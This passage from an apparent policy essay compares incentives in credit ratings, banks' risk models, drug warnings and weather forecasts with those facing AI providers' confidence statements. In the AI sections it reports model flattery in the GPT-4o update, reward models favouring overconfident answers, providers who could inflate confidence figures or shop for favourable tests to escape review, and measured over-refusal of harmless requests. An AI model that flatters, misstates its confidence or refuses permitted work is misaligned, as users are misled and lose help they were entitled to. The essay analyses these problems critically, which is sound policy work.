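Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's rise to test whether more competition between rating agencies, which legislators often proposed before the crisis, improves corporate bond ratings. They found that in industries where Fitch's share of ratings grew more, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and those grades predicted defaults less well. Fitch's share in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but the growth varied widely between industries.

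In one test, S&P's ratings were much less able to separate risky companies from safe ones when Fitch's market share was high. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Company accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, so the result is unlikely to be explained by defaults there being harder to foresee. The result also held when the researchers used only the growth that could have been forecast from Fitch's 1995 share. They suggest that agencies protect their reputations to keep future profits, which competition reduces. Slow feedback further weakens the incentive to protect a reputation, because a bond may run for 10 or 20 years after its first rating.

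Competition improved ratings in other settings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered that market. Griffin and colleagues cite another in which S&P's corporate ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, which was paid by investors. The effect of competition may depend more on who pays the new competitor than on the number of competitors.

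### When the law rewards a good grade

Many buyers needed a high grade more than an accurate one. Ratings determined how much capital banks and insurers had to hold and which securities pension funds and money market funds could buy. International bank rules required half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones, though Benmelech and Dlugosz note that US banks did not yet have to apply the newest version of those rules in 2008.

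A fund that could not legally buy risky B-rated loans could buy the AAA tranche of a pool of such loans, and that tranche paid more interest than a AAA corporate bond. The fund had little reason to complain that the rating was generous. It had even less reason to after buying, since investors "don't want rating downgrades", according to an assessment quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*.

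Congress addressed this problem in 2010 by telling regulators to remove ratings from federal rules, but regulators still needed some measure of risk. US bank regulators replaced ratings with a formula for structured securities, and asked banks to judge creditworthiness themselves for many other investments. European bank rules still use ratings for many loans. The reform made the law less dependent on the agencies' ratings, but it could not remove the temptation to understate risk, because whoever supplies a measure that determines how much capital a bank needs faces the same temptation.

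### Banks that estimated their own risk

German banks provide unusually clear evidence of that temptation. From 2007, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, based mainly on each borrower's probability of default in the next year. The supervisor had to approve each model, so banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. Banks also estimated default probabilities for loans that had not yet moved, but those estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

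*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the delay to compare banks' estimates of the same company's default probability in the same year, when one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate and another's did not. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical company with a default probability of 0.38%, that means an estimate of about 0.27% to 0.30% and a capital requirement 12.5% to 17.5% lower.

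The lower figures were also less accurate. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Yet the interest rates they charged on these loans were similar to or higher than those on other loans, which suggests that their lending staff recognised the risk. Banks with little spare capital understated risk more, as did banks whose capital requirements depended most on their loan books.

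A company's estimate did not change significantly when its existing loan moved to the new system, so nobody seems to have gone back and lowered existing estimates. Estimates fell further below actual default rates mainly for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues suggest that the new incentives affected how the models performed, as in Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A supervisor looking for falsified entries might therefore have found none.

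It also mattered who supervised a bank. When a European authority took over supervision of the largest banks, those banks had to hold more capital against loans to the same company than banks under national supervisors did. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) found that the national supervisors had treated larger banks more leniently. The revised international rules still let banks use their own models but limit how much the models can reduce their capital requirements. Once the limit is fully phased in, a bank's total requirement can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would produce.

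### What an AI provider gains from sounding sure

Developers commonly train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) reported that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that the people whose comparisons supply the training data were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Newer models may behave differently. Developers can also reward calibrated confidence, but that means giving up some of what evaluators like.

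Such preferences influenced a commercial decision in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that the training had given weight to users' thumbs-up ratings and that people who tried the update had seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The problem was flattery rather than overstated confidence, but the pressure also came from users' preferences.

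High stated confidence can also save customers money directly. Suppose an AI system processes a million documents a year for a company, and a person checks every output below 90% confidence at a cost of $5 each. If 80% of outputs meet that threshold instead of 60%, the company saves $1 million a year. A provider with inflated confidence figures could win that contract from an honest competitor, and the extra mistakes might take months to appear.

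The provider's concern for its reputation gives some protection, as it did with rating agencies, and should work best where mistakes show quickly. A programmer finds out within minutes that code does not run, but a client may not learn for years that a contract clause is invalid, so a law is more useful in cases like that.

Providers can also shop for favorable results. The same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on the prompt, the test questions and the marking, so a provider can run ten tests and publish only the best one, much as issuers shopped for ratings. A testing company that depends on providers' fees has the same incentive to please them as rating agencies had to please banks.

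Ignoring correlation between AI models' errors can understate risk, just as ignoring correlation between loan defaults can in credit tranches. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and a provider reports high confidence whenever they agree. If their errors are independent, the answers they agree on are wrong 1.2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, those answers are wrong 4.2% of the time. Sánchez's finding that models from six companies tended to fail on the same tasks suggests that independence is a poor assumption.

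### A legal threshold can hide bad answers among good ones

Suppose a law let an insurer settle claims without human review whenever an AI system's confidence was at least 95%. The system is right on 99% of 500 simple claims and 85% of 200 harder ones. If its stated confidence matched these rates, only the simple claims would skip review, and the system would get about five of them wrong.

The provider could instead report 95% for all 700. The system would be right on 495 simple claims and 170 harder ones, or 665 out of 700, which is 95%. The figures would pass any test of calibration, but all 700 claims would skip review and 35 would contain errors. The Brier score would rise only from 0.044 to 0.048. The provider would be doing what banks did with AAA tranches, using very safe material to offset as much risk as the threshold permits.

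The simplest protection is to attach no legal privilege to a high stated confidence. If legislators want such a privilege, they could base it on the error rate an independent checker finds in a random sample, with separate rates for simple and hard cases. They could also keep some human review at every level of confidence, much as the revised bank rules limit how far a bank's own model can lower its capital requirement.

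### Remedies tried on ratings

**Unsolicited ratings.** Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. The agencies can do this because companies publish accounts, whereas the issuer of a structured security could prevent a rating by withholding information about the asset pool. Unsolicited ratings stop only ratings shopping, however, and Becker and Milbourn found lower-quality ratings in a market where agencies rated nearly everything. Outside researchers can already test the stated confidence of public AI models without the provider's invitation. A law could protect that access and extend it to systems that providers sell only to businesses.

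Griffin and colleagues cite studies that found ratings paid for by investors more accurate and quicker to change than those paid for by issuers. But subscribers can easily pass ratings on to people who haven't paid, which has long been an obstacle to this model. Investors who need a high grade for legal reasons also can't be fully relied on to demand accuracy. AI customers already pay for the product, but they buy the answer and the confidence figure from the same seller. A deployer could pay a separate firm to check the figures, as long as the deployer doesn't profit from high ones.

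**Assignment of agencies.** In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would choose which agency rated each new structured security, so that issuers could not reward lenient agencies with business. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in December 2012 but did not introduce such a system, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Purely random assignment would give careful agencies no more business than careless ones. For AI, a regulator could assign testers from an approved list and give more work to those whose past findings had proved accurate.

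**Disclosure and public scoring.** If issuers had to disclose every rating they requested, investors could take the unpublished ones into account. Griffin and colleagues also want agencies to report their assumptions, fees and departures from their models. An AI law could require providers to register calibration tests before running them and to publish all the results. It could then require a third party to score the live system's confidence figures against outcomes. Public scoring has a limited effect on credit ratings because defaults are rare and slow to occur, and letter grades don't correspond to fixed probabilities. Where people can check an AI system's answers within days, public scores could reveal a provider's overconfidence before the customer's contract comes up for renewal.

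## Guard against overstated risk

A law that heavily penalizes understating risk can easily lead companies to overstate it. Suppose a manufacturer isn't sure whether its drug causes hearing loss. Adding a warning to the label would cost it $10,000 in lost sales, while leaving the warning out would cost $10 million in damages if the drug did cause hearing loss. Adding the warning is cheaper on average whenever the chance of that is above one in a thousand, so a manufacturer that was 99.8% sure its drug didn't cause hearing loss would still add it. Enough decisions like this lead to overwarning, which means listing so many risks, or exaggerating them so much, that readers can't find the important ones or stop believing them.

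### Up to 525 side effects on one label

In 2011, Duke, Friedlin and Ryan measured how many adverse events, or possible harms to patients taking the drug, American drug labels list. They downloaded the labels on the government's DailyMed website on one day in December 2009 and used a program to pick out the events. Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload* gives the results. The program found 534,125 events on 5,602 labels. The median label listed 49 different events, the mean was 69.8 and the longest list had 525. The total works out at 95 per label, more than the mean, presumably because it includes repeated mentions of the same event. About one label in ten listed more than 150 events, and 84 labels listed more than 300.

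The lists were longest in psychiatry, neurology and rheumatology, and the 200 most commonly dispensed drugs had longer lists than the rest. The median list had 43 entries for drugs approved in the 1960s and 63 for those approved in the most recent decade, according to the UCSF School of Pharmacy.

Some drugs have many side effects, so a long list on a label doesn't prove overwarning. Comparing labels between countries gives better evidence, since a drug works the same way in each. *Speaking the same language?* (Kesselheim, Franklin and colleagues, 2013) compared the labels of 20 top-selling drugs in four countries. For every 100 reactions on the American labels, the Canadian ones listed about 150, the British 85 and the Australian 79. The severity of the listed reactions did not differ, so the shorter labels had not simply dropped the trivial ones. Some of the length must therefore come from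 the habits of regulators and manufacturers. The comparison can't show which country's lists are right, because a short list may omit real dangers.

A newer count comes from OnSIDES, a public database that an AI model compiled from 47,211 US labels. According to Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Spotlights Medication Risks, Improves Drug Safety* (2025), it contains more than 3.6 million drug and adverse-event pairs, or about 76 per label. The figures give no sign that the lists have shrunk, though they don't prove growth either, because the two projects used different programs and vocabularies.

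Even boxed warnings, the strongest kind on drug labels, are common. In *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA*, Wu, Ingle and colleagues (2019) found them on 367 of 1,164 labels, or nearly one in three.

### What the FDA changed in 2006

In 1979 the FDA found, in effect, that theoretical hazards on a drug label can make the meaningful ones "lose their significance". The preamble to its *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) blamed part of this problem on lawsuits over failure to warn, which it said pushed manufacturers towards "defensive labeling". It cited a Californian suit that demanded a warning on nicotine replacement products. The FDA had rejected that warning, partly because it might persuade pregnant smokers to keep smoking. The preamble also argued that FDA approval should shield manufacturers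 from such suits, so its account of the pressure isn't neutral.

The 2006 rule put a half-page summary called "Highlights" at the top of the label, followed by a table of contents. The half-page limit doesn't include any boxed warning, which is summarized in at most 20 lines. The FDA had developed the design using focus groups and a national survey of physicians. It applied the new format only to drugs approved since mid-2001.

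Separate guidance, the FDA's *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006), advises manufacturers against "exhaustive lists" and explains what should qualify a rare event for inclusion. The evidence required depends on the harm:

- A serious event belongs on the label if there is some reason to suspect the drug, such as the timing or the drug's known pharmacology. For a type of injury that drugs typically cause, such as the death of liver tissue, a single case may be enough.
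- A minor event needs strong evidence, for example that it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when the patient resumed.
- Heart attacks in a large trial of elderly patients should stay off the label if there were no more of them than one would expect at that age, unless there is another reason to suspect the drug.

For common events the filter can be much weaker. One possible rule in the guidance is to include in a table every reaction that exceeded a chosen frequency and was more common on the drug than on a placebo. Suppose a trial records 200 kinds of symptom and the drug causes none of them. By chance, about 100 would be more common in the group that took the drug. For the short list of the most common reactions, the guidance suggests a stricter test, which requires that a reaction occur in at least 10% of patients on the drug and at least twice as often as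 on the placebo. In a trial of reasonable size, that would remove nearly all of the 100.

Labels in the new format listed more adverse events than labels in the old one, but the new format went mainly to newer drugs, which have longer lists anyway, so the difference doesn't show that the reform backfired. Two pharmacists at UCSF pointed out that the guidance isn't binding, so nobody knew how far manufacturers followed it. A count of events also can't show whether the summary works, because Highlights leaves the long list in place and puts the most important risks ahead of it. That could help doctors even as the list grows.

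The FDA has since encouraged more precise statements by recommending numerical rates for adverse reactions in its final guidance on the warning sections, according to Pink Sheet's *Warning Label Final Guidance Recommends Use Of Numeric Adverse Reaction Rates*.

### Twenty-two years to remove a warning

Hormone therapy for menopause shows how long an overstated warning can last. In 2002 a large American trial, the Women's Health Initiative, linked a combined hormone pill to breast cancer, heart disease and stroke. It found about eight extra cases of breast cancer a year per 10,000 women. The FDA put boxed warnings on these products in 2003. The trial's participants were 63 on average, but women usually seek treatment for hot flushes at around 50. A risk figure that was accurate for the participants could therefore be too high for a typical new patient.

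Later research found that the risks of menopause hormone therapy had been overstated and that the warnings may have deterred patients and doctors, according to Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy*. The FDA began removing the warnings in November 2025, and 29 companies submitted new labels at its request. For the first six products whose new labels it approved, the FDA removed the statements on cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning.

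*The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025) reported that some doctors thought the process behind the decision was flawed. It is also unclear how much harm the boxed warning did. The FDA points out that only about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription in 2020, out of roughly 41 million of about that age. But many of the others did not need treatment, and prescriptions had already fallen sharply on news of the trial, before the boxed warning existed.

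Adding the warning took about a year and removing it took 22 years. A law on AI confidence statements could create the same imbalance if it required a provider to lower its figures after bad results but never to raise them after good ones. An AI model may improve within months, so the old figure could soon be far too low.

### The Weather Channel's wet bias

In the best-known example of overstated risk, weather forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain, supposedly to avoid annoying their audience. People blame the forecaster if they get wet after a dry forecast, but soon forget carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Nate Silver made the example famous in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*.

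Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months from November 2004. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, its most frequent same-day forecast, it rained only 5.5% of the time. In the warmer half of the year, same-day forecasts averaged 26.2% and rain fell 17.6% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so the channel mainly exaggerated low chances of rain.

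Such an error would lead the builder described earlier, who can pay $20 to avoid a possible $200 loss, to cover the site after every 20% forecast. Over 100 such days, that would cost $2,000, whereas leaving the site open would cost $1,100 on average.

Bickel and Kim suspect that the channel's forecasting software caused the bias. Forecasters edited a description rather than the probabilities, changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example, and the software then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Since the software counted anything up to 29% as dry, it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as almost the same forecast. Bickel and Kim's account of the software came from Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the channel, who later told Silver that the company would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts had no bias. Annoyed viewers and the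 software may both help explain the bias, since a company has little reason to repair a tool whose errors its customers don't mind.

The channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Among its forecasts for eight days ahead, Bickel and Kim counted 1,255 at 40%, 95 at 50% and 4,082 at 60%. Bickel and colleagues explain that the channel thought viewers would take 50% as an admission of ignorance. But it rained on only about one day in five, so 50% would have been a strong statement. The 60% forecasts looked more decisive but were badly wrong. For forecasts nine days ahead, rain followed no more than 32% of the time, whatever probability the channel had given. Forecasting the average chance of rain every day would have scored better than the channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead.

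### The National Weather Service leaned the other way

The larger study by Bickel and colleagues, of forecasts from 2008 to 2010, gives a less clear-cut picture of both commercial and public forecasts than the popular story, in which a commercial channel exaggerates the chance of rain and a public service gets it right.

By then The Weather Channel's forecasts slightly understated the chance of precipitation on average. They averaged 20.8% in both halves of the year, while the observed frequencies were 21.6% and 21.9%. Its next-day forecasts for the colder months still overstated the chance, averaging 24.8% against an observed 21.6%. But the study left out same-day forecasts, where the earlier bias had been worst, so it can't show whether that bias had gone.

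The National Weather Service's average forecast chance of rain was below the observed frequency in both seasons and at every lead time in the study. The gap was smallest, at 1.7 percentage points, for next-day forecasts in the colder months. It was largest for forecasts three days ahead in the warmer months, which averaged 15.8% when rain fell 21.9% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from how Bickel and colleagues counted missing figures. The Service's website did not display a 0% chance and usually did not display 10% either, so they treated every missing figure as zero, which pulled the average down whenever the hidden figure was 10%. Hidden 10% figures would have to make up about 17% of all forecasts to explain the smallest gap, which is plausible, but about 60% to explain the largest, which is much less plausible. The Service's figures in the middle of the range were also too low, and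 adding five percentage points to next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would have improved them.

The researchers chose zero because most visitors to the website would have read a blank as zero. Users of an AI system could similarly misread a missing confidence figure, taking the answer as certain or as worthless. A law that lets providers omit the figure should therefore require them to display a phrase such as "confidence not known" in its place.

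### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

A tornado warning usually gives no probability, so the forecaster decides for everyone how likely a tornado must be before people should take shelter. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings have been false alarms. That rate may be justified. If missing a tornado does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a forecaster should warn whenever the chance exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The calculation changes if each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next warning.

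In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with a higher recent false alarm ratio. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They controlled for other influences, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways their data did not capture.

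Surveys disagree on whether people respond less to tornado warnings where false alarms are more common. Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no such relationship in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents who thought false alarms were more frequent were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter. In both studies, people's impressions of the local false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. If false alarms do make people less likely to respond, the effect probably comes from habit or local reputation, since people don't seem to keep count of false alarms.

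An experiment avoids some of these difficulties but is less realistic. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer aid. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved decisions and made volunteers more willing to follow the advice.

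The casualty study is a reason to take false alarms seriously, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment points to giving probabilities as a remedy, which suits AI well. A system that does this doesn't have to choose one threshold for all its users, so it has less need to exaggerate risk to protect the most vulnerable.

### Disclaimers and useful doubt

An AI system's hedging helps users if it varies with the chance of error, and otherwise only protects the provider. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 20. If every answer carries the sentence "AI can make mistakes", the warning is true but has no resolution, meaning that it doesn't separate likely errors from other answers. The user has to pick at random and will find four errors on average. If the system instead flags 20 answers as doubtful and 12 of those are wrong, the user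 will find 12 errors by checking those.

Disclaimers on medical answers have almost disappeared. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked successive generations of language models 500 medical questions and searched the answers for disclaimers, such as a reminder that the system is not a doctor. The share with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 0.97% for those from 2025. For models that interpret medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

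The researchers regard this as a loss of protection, and they may be right about people who don't realise that a fluent answer can be wrong. But they measured only whether answers had a disclaimer, not whether wrong answers were more likely to have one. If the old disclaimers were as common on right answers as on wrong ones, users lost a general reminder that answers can be wrong, but no information about which ones to doubt.

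Providers chose to drop the disclaimers, perhaps because customers found them tiresome. A law that made providers liable for unhedged errors would reverse that incentive, and the easiest response would be to put the same disclaimer back on every answer. Legislators should therefore not accept a standing disclaimer as a confidence statement.

### Needless refusals

Refusing to answer is the most extreme form of caution. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues tested for excessive refusals with 250 harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright under its standard instructions, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6%, so that much caution was evidently avoidable even then.

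In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui and colleagues tested a larger group of models and found that those that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Developers have since tried to avoid this trade-off. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that was still safe, rather than simply comply or refuse.

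These tests concern harmful requests, but a penalty for wrong answers could lead providers to make their systems refuse difficult questions, since refusing could improve their record.

### Why a one-sided penalty invites "50%"

Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It is right on 95% of 600 easy ones and 60% of 400 hard ones, or 81% overall. The law fines the provider when stated confidence exceeds the share of right answers, but does nothing when it falls short. The provider considers four policies:

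| Stated confidence | Overstatement | Gap in either direction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on easy questions, 60% on hard ones | 0 points | 0 points | 0.125 |
| 81% on everything | 0 points | 0 points | 0.154 |
| 99% on everything | 18 points | 18 points | 0.186 |
| 50% on everything | 0 points | 31 points | 0.250 |

The one-sided fine penalizes only the provider that says 99%. The provider that says "50%" on everything runs no risk of a fine, although it helps users the least of the four. A provider trying to avoid the fine would naturally choose 50%, because any lower figure on a yes-or-no question would imply that the opposite answer was more likely to be right.

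Under a rule that penalizes only overconfidence, chance strengthens the incentive to understate confidence. Suppose a provider states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and each has a 90% chance of being right. Fewer than 90 will turn out right about 42% of the time, so the provider faces a large risk of a fine for a correct statement. Stating 84% would cut that risk to about 2%. Even a well-meaning provider would therefore understate its confidence, and would do so more with a smaller sample.

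Penalising stated confidence that is too low as well as too high, with some allowance for chance, stops a provider from avoiding penalties by stating 50%. The provider can still state 81% for every answer, because that figure matches its overall accuracy. The Brier score ranks the policies in the right order, with separate figures for easy and hard questions in first place.

A legislator might want to punish overconfidence more severely, since a wrong answer that sounds certain usually does more harm than a right one that sounds doubtful. The obvious method distorts the figures. Suppose the penalty is (1 − f)² for a right answer and three times f² for a wrong one, where f is the stated confidence. If the chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is lowest at

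f = p / (p + 3(1 − p))

Under the formula, a provider whose true figure is 90% would do best to state 75%, and one whose true figure is 50% would do best to state 25%. Users who didn't know the formula would then doubt the answers too much. It is better to apply extra caution when deciding whether to act on an answer. If providers state the true figure, the same figure can serve both a hospital that requires 99% before it acts without a second opinion and a student who accepts 60% when looking for a film title.

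The scoring must also cover questions the system doesn't answer. If the provider in the example declined all 400 hard questions, its accuracy would rise from 81% to 95% and its Brier score would improve to 0.048, but users would lose 240 right answers. A tester could prevent this by giving every provider the same questions and treating each refusal or missing figure as a statement of 50%, which gives that question a Brier score of 0.25. The provider that declined the hard questions would then score 0.129, slightly worse than the 0.125 it would have got by answering them with honest figures.

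## Choose wording that people use

An honest confidence figure does no good if people skip it, misread it, or understand it but act as they would have without it. Researchers have studied these failures for decades in drug warnings, which are meant to change what doctors prescribe and what patients take. Experiments on AI confidence statements are newer, and most results so far are disappointing.

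### How often prescribers ignore boxed warnings

Doctors follow some boxed warnings much more often than others. *FDA drug prescribing warnings* (2006) examined the insurance claims of 929,958 members of ten American health plans over 30 months from January 1999. More than 40% of members received at least one drug with a boxed warning that could apply to them. Doctors rarely gave pregnant women drugs that the box ruled out for them, and almost never prescribed either of two drugs that affect heart rhythm alongside a medicine that its box ruled out. But when the box called for a laboratory test before treatment, 49.6% of treatments began without one.

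The rate of violations also depends on which patients one counts. California Healthline's *Doctors Prescribe Treatments Despite Blackbox Warnings* describes a study of 324,548 outpatients in the Boston area in 2002, of whom 33,778 received a drug with a boxed warning. Doctors violated the warning for 2,354 patients, or 0.7% of all the outpatients but 7% of those who received a boxed drug. Fewer than 1% of the violations led to detectable harm.

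To follow a ban on a drug combination, a doctor only has to avoid prescribing it, and a pharmacist may catch a mistake. When a label calls for a test, somebody has to order it, wait and read the result. A low confidence figure on an AI answer is like the call for a test, because a busy person has to do extra work to act on it.

Boxed warnings are also inconsistent between similar drugs. In 2011, Panagiotou and colleagues compared top-selling drugs with others of the same class and found 15 boxed warnings that did not appear in a box on a similar drug's label. In ten cases the similar drug's label mentioned the risk only in ordinary text, and in the other five it didn't mention it at all. Some of these inconsistencies may reflect real differences between the drugs or in the evidence about them. But a doctor who chooses the drug without a box may not be choosing a safer one. Such comparisons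 are hard to make because the boxes are scattered across separate labels. For *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) had to assemble their own list of 626 drugs in 250 classes.

The same could happen with AI. If two research assistants make the same number of mistakes but only one shows how uncertain its answers are, customers may prefer the other. A requirement to state confidence should therefore apply to all competing products at the same time and in the same format.

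### What happened after major warnings

Montelukast, an asthma drug, received a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects in March 2020. In *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026) followed monthly groups of roughly 600,000 to 750,000 insured patients with asthma. Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 non-users started the drug each month. The rate then fell by 1.7 per 1,000, or nearly 30%, and stayed down. Total use fell only about 5%, from 160 patients per 1,000 to 152 by the end of 2022, so most people already taking the drug evidently continued.

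The pandemic began in the same month and kept many patients away from doctors. This could explain part of the early drop in new users, but it less easily explains why the drop lasted two years. The warning advised doctors to judge each case individually, but use declined in every age group and at every level of severity.

Shanmugam and colleagues list earlier studies with mixed results. Prescribing fell after boxed warnings on some antidepressants and a stomach drug. It did not fall measurably after boxed warnings on bupropion, which is used to treat depression and help people quit smoking, or for the painkiller tramadol around the time of surgery. Prescriptions for one class of antibiotics fell after a warning about nerve damage but not after a later warning about tears in the main artery.

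Publicity may matter more than the label. In January 2013 the FDA warned that the sleeping pill Ambien could leave people drowsy the next day, and the news media covered the warning widely. According to the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy's *A Framework for Evaluating the Impact of Prescription Drug Postmarketing Safety Labeling* (2019), prescriptions for high doses fell and those for low doses rose. When the FDA changed the label in May, there was much less coverage and prescribing did not change further. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found a similar pattern for antidepressants in the Netherlands and Britain, where use shifted during periods of intense coverage but still doubled over the decade.

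A warning can also drive people away from a useful product without sending them to a better one. In July 2009, the FDA added a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric effects to Chantix, a drug for quitting smoking. Its use fell considerably, but use of nicotine patches and similar aids did not rise, so some smokers may have gone without treatment. A large trial published in 2016 found no significant increase in psychiatric effects, and the FDA removed the warning that December, according to *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*.

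### The dispute over antidepressants and young people

The most serious claim against any boxed warning is that it caused deaths. The FDA reviewed 23 trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents and found that the drugs raised the odds of suicidal thoughts and behaviour by about 71% compared with a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The agency announced a boxed warning in October 2004 because it wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, and later extended the warning to young adults.

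*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) identified 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and kept the 11 that met its design standards. Several found that young people had fewer mental health visits, diagnoses and prescriptions. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a stand-in for suicide attempts, and deaths by suicide then rose markedly. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did.

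Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, had already argued that the evidence that the warning caused harm was weak. A widely cited study attributed a rise in youth suicides over all of 2004 to the warning, which came only in October, and the rate barely changed in 2005. Another study linked fewer prescriptions to more poisonings, but prescribing in its data had changed by less than one percentage point. They doubt that poisonings measure suicide attempts. They also point out that prescriptions and youth suicides in the United States both rose in later years.

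The 2024 review addressed some of these problems by excluding weaker designs, but it still relied partly on poisonings, and trends over time cannot rule out other causes. Experts and regulators remain divided. In October 2026, Pies argued in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among the young. In the same month, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new and updated safety information for patients. This includes a card about suicidal behaviour, which pharmacies could stock before the card is added to medicine packs (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings*).

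Researchers had plenty of data on whether people avoided the drug but almost none on whether doctors took the precaution that the warning was meant to encourage. Regardless of how the dispute is settled, deployers' logs should therefore record the action that legislators want confidence statements to encourage, such as checking a doubtful answer.

### What readers take "common" and "rare" to mean

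The frequency words on European drug labels have official definitions, but readers don't share them. Knapp, Raynor and Berry gave 120 patients who took statins, which lower cholesterol, a description of a side effect in words or in numbers, and asked how likely it was. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, report the average answers:

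| Official term | Official range | Estimate from the word | Estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% to 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "rare" overestimated the risk by a factor of at least 180. Those who read a number also overestimated it, but by far less.

In *Words or numbers?*, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) combined ten randomized trials by Berry, Knapp and their colleagues. People who read words gave higher average estimates of a side effect's likelihood than people who read numbers, by 32 percentage points for "very common", 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". Readers of numbers were also more satisfied with the information and more willing to take the drug. However, nearly all the participants were imagining an illness and answered immediately after reading. Even among people who had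 just read the number, only between 9% and 50% repeated it correctly. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some people struggle with numbers and that others think their own risk is above average.

Choosing better words probably wouldn't help. *Risk communication in clinical trials* asked people to pick the official European term for a given frequency. For 1 in 200, only 29% chose the correct term, "uncommon", and 45% chose "common". Other studies that Büchter and colleagues cite asked patients what "almost never" meant, and the average answer was about one in ten.

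Two studies suggest that a number with a word is better than a word alone, and that a number alone may be better still. In surveys in 24 countries, reported by Budescu and colleagues in 2014, readers interpreted the UN climate panel's terms, such as "very likely", as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought their interpretations nearer to the panel's meaning. In a trial with 339 people, described by Yang and colleagues, adding a word to the number raised participants' estimates of how likely each side effect of a cancer drug was, and the increase was significant for four of the side effects.

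An AI provider that follows an official scale could therefore frighten some users by writing "errors are rare", or sound less sure than it is by writing "very likely correct". The misunderstanding would vary with the word and the reader, so no provider could correct for it in advance.

### The drug facts box

Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and Gilbert Welch, physicians who studied how people understand medical risk, designed the drug facts box as a one-page alternative to the dense text of American drug advertisements. The box is a table with one column for people who took the drug and another for people who took a placebo or a different drug. The rows show the share of each group who benefited or had each side effect.

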